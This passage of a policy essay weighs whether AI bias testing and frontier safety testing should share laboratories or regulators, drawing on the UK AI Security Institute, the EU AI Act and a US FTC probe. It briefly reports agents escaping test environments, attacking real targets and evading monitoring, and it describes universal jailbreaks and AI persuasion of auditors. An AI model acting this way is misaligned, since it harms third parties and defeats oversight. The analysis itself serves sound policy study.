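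Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the software is fair and the tester checks 20 separate groups at the 5% significance level, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that is only noise. She can set a stricter threshold, but then she needs more cases to detect real gaps.

Capability testers and safety engineers often have a different problem, showing that something almost never happens. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean trials is the p that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

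If a model completes 1,560 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 520. That rate would be very good for hiring software but far too high for a chatbot that must not explain how to make a toxin. At that rate, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would fail about 19,000 times a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure, and up to ten failures a day would still be consistent with that result. If one trial fails, the same bound takes about 4.7 million trials.

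At one cent per automated prompt, 3 million trials would cost $30,000, which a government can easily afford. If a specialist had to spend half an hour on each trial, the same number would take about 900 years of full-time work. So testers can bound the rate of rare failures only where a machine can run and grade the test.

Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as their tests, but that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one context carries over to another. This problem is manageable for hiring software, since next month's applicants will probably resemble last month's, but it is much worse for weapons, because an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. In February 2026 AISI published an automated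 technique that finds "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. A model could pass 3 million ordinary trials and still fail nearly every time for someone who has found one.

### What one laboratory could share

A joint laboratory would still save something, and the table compares what the two kinds of test need.

| What testers need | Bias | Dangerous capabilities |
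|---|---|---|
| Model access | The product as a company or employer uses it | The model before release, ideally also with its safeguards off |
| Test software | Tools that run many cases and record the answers | The same, plus simulated computer networks for agents |
| Statistics | Comparing groups | Bounding rare failures |
| Staff who can run models | Yes | Yes, including people skilled at getting the best out of a model |
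| Rules on disclosure | Protect applicants' data and trade secrets | Also hold back details that would help an attacker |
| Security clearance | Rarely | Often |
| Weapons or cyber expertise | No | Yes |
| Secure computing | Enough to protect personal data | Enough to contain an agent that tries to get out |
| Affected communities as judges | Yes, on what is insulting or unfair | Seldom |
| Legal knowledge of discrimination | Yes | No |

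The first five rows list the shared capacities, of which software is the easiest to share. AISI publishes its test toolkit, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a labour regulator can use it without merging with another institution. Computing is also cheap for a bias test like the one above, at about $31 for 3,120 CVs at a cent each. The expensive part is deciding which groups to compare, what counts as a similar applicant, and whether the employer can lawfully justify a gap. A laboratory that mostly tests models for weapons-related capabilities wouldn't have people who know this.

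The need for engineers is a better reason to share capacity. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while a small equality regulator may have nobody who can run a large test. If AISI lent the regulator two engineers, it would give up about 2% of its technical staff, and the regulator might be able to test software that it otherwise couldn't test at all.

Testers for bias and for dangerous capabilities can't easily share access to models. AISI gets advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.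 A labour regulator investigating a British employer doesn't depend on Washington in this way, and it normally wants access to the product already in use, not an unreleased model.

Combining the two kinds of testing could even make it harder for a laboratory to get access to models. A company may hesitate to volunteer its newest model for a weapons test if the same laboratory could pass evidence to a regulator that fines companies for discrimination. A legal duty to provide access would remove that problem, but it would require a government willing to pass the law and companies within that government's jurisdiction.

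The needs in the last five rows tend to pull the work towards different parts of government. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The United States formed a taskforce called TRAINS to do such testing, with experts from defence, energy, homeland security, health research and the National Security Agency. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Tests for dangerous capabilities also increasingly need secure, contained computing, which isn't necessary for running CVs through hiring software. AISI tightened its own test environment in 2026, after agents in one of its cyber tests acted without permission against real people and organisations.

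### Why the UK institute dropped bias

The UK government has tried both a narrow and a broad remit for its work on AI safety. When it introduced the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it said that existing processes were the best way to deal with wider risks such as bias and discrimination. But the remit of the institute it launched that month included these risks, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, promised that the institute would explore everything from social harms such as bias to "the most extreme risks of all".

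The plan named four areas for testing: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The UK government expected to run some of these tests after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. The institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system "safe".

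On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

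Kyle therefore kept the institute working on harms that have an attacker behind them, including both everyday fraud and biological weapons, and removed the ones that require a judgement about fairness or speech, rather than separating everyday harms from catastrophic ones. This is close to what the accident research would suggest, since fraud shares methods with large cyberattacks, while biased hiring has little in common with either.

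In a letter to the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave several reasons. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that his department was already working on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

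Kyle (2025) also claimed in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament from the same day, that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed discrimination among the early priorities for testing. It fits the institute's publications better. AISI's blog goes back to February 2024, and no post from before or after the change is mainly about discrimination, although some of the early general posts may have covered it. So the UK had a broad remit on paper for 15 months but put most of its visible effort into the narrower priorities Kyle described. This period therefore provides little evidence on whether testing for bias and testing for dangerous capabilities help each other.

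Critics wanted AISI to return to its broader scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address bias if AISI wasn't going to. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, argued that if the government ignored the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

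Birtwistle's complaint is the stronger one, because it holds even if AISI is the wrong place for bias tests. Kyle could point to programmes that support new solutions, but those are different from a permanent team that tests systems. If nobody else tests for bias, AISI's narrow remit leaves a gap, though a testing team at an equality regulator could fill it.

How much the public lost depends on what AISI could have found. It tests some advanced models before release, so it could in theory have caught a bias in time for the developer to fix it. But hiring software combines a model with the employer's instructions and data, and a model that treats CVs fairly in a general test may treat them unfairly once told to look for "energetic" candidates. Testing before release can therefore only partly replace testing the finished product. AISI could still run a standard set of paired CVs on each new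 model for very little money, and a regulator with legal expertise could design the set and interpret the results.

Other critics disliked the change for different reasons. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), from a US research institute that is often critical of AI companies, warned against superficial checks that would clear AI for military use before it was ready. It also called for evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. This criticism applies equally to broad and narrow institutes, because both would rely on the companies for access. The Center for Data Innovation, which campaigns for wider use of AI, would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology (Bhatti, *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*). That institute would also have had a broad remit,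 but without the focus on harm.

There is also a political argument for Kyle's choice. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help a terrorist make a nerve agent, but people disagree sharply about what counts as bias or as a limit on free speech. An institute that ruled on those questions could lose its funding or its access when a government with different views took office. Supporters of bundling expect everyday harms to bring in allies, but some would bring in opponents too. The multitask model gives another reason for caution, because bias tests are easier to count than prevented attacks and so could slowly take over the staff's time.

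### What the American institute kept

The United States made a similar change four months later, on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the cover of national security, and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

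CAISI's job is to help develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with companies, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. The tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also assesses foreign AI systems, including whether they contain hidden backdoors, and represents US interests against what the Commerce Department considers burdensome foreign regulation. The list includes neither discrimination nor loss of control, so the emphasis on "demonstrable" risks may exclude both everyday harms and the most speculative catastrophes.

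Reactions were milder than in Britain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because CAISI is supposed to uphold national-security standards without letting them limit innovators.

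Australia's institute still has "safety" in its name. Under an agreement that Australia and Britain signed in May 2026, it and AISI share information about advanced models, evaluation methods and research, and may exchange staff. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, an announcement by the British technology ministry, gives cyberattacks as its main example. The partnership is about frontier AI, whatever else the Australian institute does at home. AISI and CAISI also cooperate on frontier AI, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. These institutes pool capacity with foreign bodies that study the same hazards, which seems easier than pooling it with domestic bodies that study different ones.

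### What the narrow remit still covers

Despite its narrower remit, AISI does a surprising amount of work on everyday harms. In 2026 it published a method for measuring how much AI models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. It studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, and found that the way people phrase their messages affects it. It built a benchmark in five languages to check whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. With the government's Future of Work Unit, it ran a pilot study of how much AI improves workers' productivity. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how people use advanced AI in areas such as schools, finance and critical infrastructure.

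AISI has also kept its political support despite its narrow remit. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that its budget is £66 million a year, and that on 24 October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This is evidence against the claim that an institute needs everyday complaints to survive, but it comes from a year of alarming cyber incidents. American civil defence also had plenty of support while people were frightened, and lost it in quieter years. The real test of a narrow institute would be whether its support lasted through a decade without alarming incidents.

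AISI's work on persuasion is the most useful case for comparing the two kinds of testing. The government's 2023 plan listed persuasion twice, once among capabilities that attackers could misuse and once among societal impacts. After AISI was renamed, persuasion stayed within its remit under the heading "human influence". AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes a study, published in *Science* in December 2025, that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive.

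*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans at persuasion. Hackenburg and several of the others work at AISI or the University of Oxford. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

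The AI was more persuasive than every group of people. Its advantage was 4.6 points over 56 elite debaters, who had spent about eight hours on paid research, and 5.9 points over professional canvassers. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the debaters' gap but did not close it. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

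The study combined the two methods of testing. Like capability testers, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to get the models' best performance, telling them to use the most persuasive strategy found in earlier research. Like bias testers, they estimated an average effect on ordinary people, and they needed thousands of participants because they were looking for gaps of about five points. They also tested the AI's advantage in 49 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and found it was significant in 45. A team with expertise only in weapons or only in discrimination law could not have done this work.

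The results matter for harms of very different sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams and disinformation, and the possibility that the companies or states with the best AI could gain much more influence over the public. They add that an AI system with the wrong goals could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. The experiments tested none of these directly. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, usually of about 14 minutes, whereas many people would ignore a message from a stranger.

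The study's fourth experiment comes closest to an everyday harm. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, conversations with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence. The appeal was honest, but a criminal could use the same skill to collect for a fake charity.

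How long persuasion lasts matters more for political manipulation than for fraud. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted to change a country's politics would therefore have to keep reaching the same people, which would give platforms and officials more chances to notice. Fraud can succeed even if the effect fades quickly, because the victim only has to believe the fraudster until the money is sent.

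## Regulators that handle both discrimination complaints and frontier AI

Institutions that do different work can share a reporting channel or a test laboratory without merging. A regulator is harder to share because it also writes rules, chooses whom to investigate and imposes fines, and its director has to divide one staff among these duties. Governments have long run agencies with several missions, and researchers have studied which missions suffer.

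### When an agency neglects one of its goals

American agencies do well at some of the goals Congress gives them and badly at others. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains the difference with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers who have several tasks. In his account, an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even when the staff share Congress's aims and are independent of the industry they regulate, because Congress rewards the results it can see.

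His main case is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Managers could count the timber each forest sold but had no comparable figure for wildlife. For many years the planning rules set numerical limits for timber and much vaguer standards for everything else, and supervisors judged field staff partly by whether they met timber quotas. Staff training also favored timber, since most recruits were foresters who had learned to judge themselves by how well they managed it. The Service gave the other goals much more weight only in the later 1980s and the 1990s, partly because it had begun to hire people from other professions.

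Preventing an AI catastrophe is hard to measure, but it less clearly conflicts with handling complaints. Logging an old forest destroys habitat, whereas a company can usually correct its hiring software without making its most advanced model more dangerous. The two AI missions conflict mainly in competing for staff and the director's attention. The Forest Service example also suggests that an agency's first recruits may matter as much as its founding law. An AI regulator that grew out of a consumer office would hire lawyers and caseworkers, who might treat weapons tests as a sideline. If it grew out of a security institute, its engineers might treat discrimination the same way.

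According to Biber, economists and political scientists most often suggest splitting such agencies, but he thinks this remedy has limited use. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would have to coordinate constantly, and whoever coordinated them would again have several conflicting goals. A general-purpose AI model can create the same difficulty. If an equality regulator ordered a developer to retrain a model that marks down older job applicants, the retraining might weaken the model's refusal to help with weapons, so a security body would want to test it again. If the hiring software used a simple scoring formula instead, the two bodies would have nothing to coordinate.

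Another of Biber's remedies is to keep the agency intact and have a second agency monitor it. The second agency may be limited to commenting on decisions, or it may have binding power over them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service does when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. Commenting takes few resources, but the first agency can easily ignore it. Binding powers change its behaviour more but also lead to lawsuits and delay.

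### What performance ratings show

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested whether regulators with other duties do worse. He used the ratings that the White House budget office under George W. Bush gave federal programmes for how far they achieved their goals. Of 144 agencies, 38 combined regulation with other work, such as running services or giving out grants. These averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after he allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning, and the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

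These regulators scored 49.0 on one kind of programme and 48.2 on the other, so the averages don't show that they usually sacrifice one mission to the other. The averages could still combine some agencies that neglected regulation with others that neglected everything else. Staff confusion about priorities explained only part of the gap.

The ratings also reflect politics. Agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. A difference in leaning like that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior was associated with a gap of about 11 points, which is larger than the effect of mixing missions.

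For AI, the main limit of Carrigan's data is how he sorted the agencies. He looked for regulators that also did something other than regulate. An office that handled hiring complaints and frontier safety would do two kinds of regulation, so he would have put it in the higher-scoring group. We therefore can't tell from his data whether such an office would do badly.

His mathematical model is more useful here. In it, a legislature decides whether to give two goals to one agency or to two. Conditions then change, making each goal easier or harder to reach. A joint agency can respond by moving staff between the goals, which separate agencies can't do. However, the joint agency is unsure how much weight the legislature puts on each goal, so it hedges by dividing its resources more evenly than the legislature would like. The legislature might want 80 of 100 staff working on catastrophic risk and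 get 50 because nobody made that clear to the director.

Carrigan finds that moving staff helps a lot and hedging does a lot of harm when conditions affect the two goals in unrelated ways. When both goals get harder or easier together, moving staff helps little, and hedging does little harm because the legislature itself wants a more even split. He also finds that a joint agency suits a legislature that badly wants both goals met at once. In his 2017 book on the subject, he similarly concludes that combining missions can still be better.

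A joint AI regulator has most of its advantage in ordinary years, when a drop in complaints might free staff to help inspect a laboratory. The advantage would shrink if fraud and mass harm happened at the same time, as it would for a shared reserve of staff.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service

Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics had complained since the 1960s that its safety programme was too weak to prevent a disaster. Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development work to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Five years after the split, the Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant the new commission regulated. A separate safety regulator was evidently not enough to prevent an accident, although nobody can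 know whether the old commission would have done worse. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, Japan similarly moved nuclear safety regulation out of the ministry that promoted the industry.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, sold leases for offshore oil and gas, regulated the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and several million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

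Carrigan doubts that the agency's design explains as much as Salazar thought. The department created the agency in 1982 partly to undo an earlier split, in which two bureaus duplicated some offshore work and overlooked other parts. One of them, the US Geological Survey, was a scientific organisation that chronically failed to collect royalties. The new agency therefore put leasing and safety side by side, but kept revenue collection in a separate group with its own location, skills and computer systems.

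The revenue group drew repeated criticism in Congress, which would be surprising if revenue had crowded out safety. The offshore group won awards and attracted little criticism until 2010. Congress then increased the revenue group's funding at the expense of the offshore group. Money went to the mission with the visible failures, and the same could happen at a joint AI regulator. A backlog of hiring complaints could draw funds away from frontier AI oversight, even if the staff who watch frontier models never neglected their work.

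Leasing and safety were harder to separate because the same group did both. Carrigan accepts that the two could have conflicted. But presidents, Congress and much of the public all wanted more offshore drilling from the mid-1990s, and he thinks this explains much of the agency's cooperative attitude to the industry. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians. Carrigan also notes that offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's final year as regulator, but officials could infer little from this about the chance of a very large one. BP's refinery managers had been similarly reassured by their injury rates before the Texas City explosion.

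Both splits separated safety from promotion or revenue, not small harms from large ones. Success at safety can directly damage promotion or revenue, and vice versa. For example, a strict inspector may close a plant that a promoter wants open. A complaints office gains nothing when an AI laboratory takes more risks, so these cases are weak evidence against having one regulator handle both discrimination and frontier safety. They are more relevant to testing bodies inside departments with a duty to promote AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the technology ministry, and its American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary said that standards would no longer limit innovators.

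### Bank failures and unfair loans

American bank regulators are a closer comparison. For decades the Federal Reserve and two other agencies checked banks both for the risk of failure, which can spread through the whole economy, and for unfair treatment of customers, such as unfair loans that harm one household at a time.

*Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* follows the regulators' annual reports from the 1960s to 2006, including how often they examined banks for each purpose. The regulators' attention to consumer rules rose and fell with the agencies' own history, the political climate and financial crises. The paper concludes that these influences determined how well the regulators did their consumer work, and that the emphasis on regulatory structure as a cause of failure is doubtful. If this is right, a law that makes one AI agency responsible for both discrimination and frontier safety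 won't determine for long how the agency prioritizes them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Carrigan recounts, Congress moved consumer protection from the bank regulators to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created in 2010. The bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had a single mission and a head appointed by the president. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, whose current and former chairmen had argued that knowledge from bank inspections helped them set interest rates and handle crises. It therefore separated the missions that seemed to interfere with each other and kept together those that seemed to help each other.

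In this case critics thought the everyday mission had suffered, the opposite of the fear behind premise 4. Complaints may be easier to count than catastrophes, but the count matters only if people in power pay attention to it, and the Federal Reserve's leaders had more pressing concerns. The new bureau had a different weakness, because officials could halt its work without disrupting the supervision of bank safety. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, and the administration later tried to dismiss most of them. This would have been harder when the same examiners did both jobs.

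### How governments divide AI oversight

No government has yet given one agency full responsibility for both discrimination complaints and frontier AI. Existing arrangements and the main British proposal combine some functions and keep others separate.

| Arrangement | Shared functions | Who has the scarce specialists |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One law, with national authorities able to get help from the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and a panel of independent scientists |
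| California | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Mostly outside research groups and the companies |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Powers to demand records and sue over harm to consumers | The companies, research groups and the Commerce Department's testing centre |
| United Kingdom now | Informal contact between regulators | The AI Security Institute |
| Single UK regulator, as proposed | Complaints, codes of practice, monitoring and sanctions | The AI Security Institute, unless the new body hired its own |

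### One European law on two timetables

The EU's AI Act covers both biased hiring software and the largest general-purpose models, but divides the work among three kinds of institution. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

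National market surveillance authorities supervise high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on these systems. If the documents don't show whether someone broke discrimination law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This arrangement is close to Biber's idea of a second agency that watches the first. The equality body can do more than comment, but it can't block a product.

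The Act also lets regulators of everyday AI harms draw on frontier expertise. If a national authority can't finish investigating hiring software because the developer of the underlying model won't provide information, it can ask the AI Office to get that information. National authorities can also call on the independent scientists who advise the AI Office. An equality commission in a small country therefore doesn't have to hire people who understand large models.

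The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software were due to start the same month, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the Commission can fine the developer of a frontier model, while the maker of biased hiring software has no high-risk duties. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer under older discrimination law, but the software company doesn't yet have to keep the documents that might help her case.

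The Commission said the delay happened because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, though it looks like frontier AI pushed everyday harm aside. Writing standards for thousands of products in many sectors takes longer than supervising a few large developers. Still, the delay shows that a coalition can win one law covering both kinds of harm and get only half of it on time.

When both demands peak, the separation protects each side from the other's ordinary workload. A wave of complaints about hiring software in Spain would occupy Spanish officials but not the AI Office. The separation is weakest when national authorities request help, which the AI Office must provide within 30 days. To use invented numbers, if each of the 27 member states sent one request a month from 2028, and each request took one specialist a week, the requests would take 324 weeks of work a year, or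 about seven full-time specialists. The search for early signs of danger has no such deadline, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that staff would answer the requests first.

### Separate bodies in the American states

California gives each kind of harm to a different body. Its Civil Rights Department takes complaints about discrimination at work, and state rules have made clear since October 2025 that this includes discrimination by automated hiring systems. A separate privacy agency writes the rules on automated decisions that use personal data. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports on frontier models that SB 53 requires. New York divides the work similarly. Its financial regulator will receive reports on frontier models from January 2027, and its Division of Human Rights takes discrimination complaints.

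These states do use the same office to litigate both kinds of cases. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a frontier developer, and he also enforces the state's consumer and civil-rights laws. This combined authority let Rob Bonta's lawyers use general consumer law in their lawsuit against OpenAI when the special reporting law didn't apply.

Separate bodies protect discrimination complaints well in a crisis. If an AI company's agents attacked a power grid, investigators at the Civil Rights Department would continue with their cases. The emergency office would have more trouble, because it might be dealing with wildfires that week and has few people who can interpret a frontier model's behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, outside researchers whom OpenAI had let in did that work. The attorney general's lawyers would have to choose which cases to take first,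 but most lawsuits can wait.

The states' main weakness is in noticing when problems are connected. The privacy agency might hear that a chatbot is revealing users' personal details, while the emergency office hears that the same company's agent has found a way round its monitoring. Both problems could come from one flaw in how the company controls its models, but neither office has the job of comparing the reports. Attorneys general do pool their work. After 15 states demanded information from OpenAI in August 2026, eight attorneys general sued the company that autumn under consumer-protection laws, as Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Sharing lawyers among states that face the same company is easier than sharing them among offices of one state that face different problems.

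### A consumer agency investigates AI laboratories

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that handles consumer fraud and unfair competition, is the clearest case of an everyday regulator turning to frontier safety. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation came after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. An FTC official told ABC News that the agency was looking into "unfair or deceptive acts" and could issue formal demands for information, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

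The agency soon sent subpoenas to both companies. Engadget reports that these asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and material about privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to seek testimony from senior executives. The combination makes legal sense because the FTC has no frontier safety law to enforce but can act against a company that misleads consumers. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its internal records described repeated failures, investigators could compare the two without deciding how safe a frontier model should be.

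The FTC's general powers are an advantage because they let it demand records about rogue agents even if Congress didn't foresee them. The agency also already knew the industry. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, recalls its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. That inquiry looked at competition rather than safety, but it showed staff how these companies depend on each other. The FTC's powers were also stronger than the voluntary commitments the White House had just obtained. President Trump had hosted the technology executives who signed them the day before the FTC confirmed its probe, and he called the commitments "morally" binding.

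Consumer law fits frontier risk badly in other ways. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That is easy to argue about a scam but much harder about a model that only a company's own staff use. If the company made no promises about the model, it wouldn't have deceived anyone either. The FTC can normally seek civil penalties only when a company has broken an FTC rule or an earlier order, so its first case against a laboratory might end with an order and no fine.

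Technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test for dangerous capabilities, but companies cooperate with them voluntarily. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, but would probably need the centre, or an outside group such as METR, to interpret the answers. Federal legal power and technical expertise are therefore in different places, as they were in California after the Hugging Face breach. A third body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, handles discrimination at work. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results rather than intent, which include most complaints about biased hiring software. If one agency had handled both discrimination and frontier safety, the dispute over that order could also have affected the funding and leadership of its safety work.

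If fraud and frontier AI incidents peaked at the same time, the FTC would have to divide its lawyers between them. It receives millions of fraud reports a year, and a wave of cloned-voice scams would add many more. It can ask a court for an urgent order to stop a company, but it has no emergency staff and cannot stop a model on its own. Engadget notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. This conflict is closer to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, than to anything in the FTC's fraud work.

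### The British proposal for a single regulator

Britain came closest to a proposal for full bundling in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report, which followed more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The examples in its summary are mostly everyday harms, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

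The new body would be independent and have a basis in law. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that it would be the central contact for concerns about AI, oversee AI firms, monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice, and impose sanctions. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says that the committee wants to prohibit certain activities, including developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, after a public consultation on the details. One regulator could therefore have to handle an unfair disciplinary case and enforce a ban on superintelligence.

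One of the committee's two main reasons is that people fall through gaps between regulators. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office (the privacy regulator) and Ofcom (the communications regulator) all deal with AI, but none focuses only on it, and nobody coordinates them. The other reason is that British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, while the developers who design it can pass liability on to their customers. The committee wants developers to share the responsibility.

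The argument about developers is the better one for bundling. A few companies build the models behind many hiring tools and also run the most advanced research. Officials who inspect such a company for one purpose will learn who makes its decisions, how it records failures and whether it answers honestly, which is also useful for the other purpose. The argument about gaps supports coordination more than merger, because someone could have the job of finding gaps without taking over the regulators on either side of them.

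Most of the regulators opposed a merger. Those who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to a "single super-regulator", according to Computer Weekly, and stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology. The Information Commissioner's Office said that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". A witness argued in evidence published by UK Parliament that organisations have the same existing legal responsibilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method, and that the AI Security Institute adds technical understanding to the regulators' work.

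An earlier inquiry into standards in public life reached the same view. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports that the committee thought a new AI regulator would "inevitably overlap" with regulators that already had to deal with AI in their own sectors. The committee wanted a central body to advise those regulators instead.

These objections are convincing for most everyday harms. A financial regulator knows what a fair loan decision looks like, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this or keep asking. The objections are much weaker for frontier AI, where there is no existing regulator to overlap with. ITPro reports the committee's finding that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power, and that regulators can't test a system before release or stop the release if the risks are unacceptable. According to Computer Weekly, Baroness Chakrabarti,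 a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with medicines, for which Britain has a specialist regulator. But a government could fill that gap with a small frontier regulator, to which the regulators' objections would hardly apply, and leave discrimination complaints with existing regulators.

In *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposes a middle course. Holmes has drafted a bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate the regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. The Authority would be similar to the coordinating organisation that Quarantelli recommended for disasters. Holmes cites an Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 89% public support for an independent AI regulator, but people can support independence without wanting one body to do everything.

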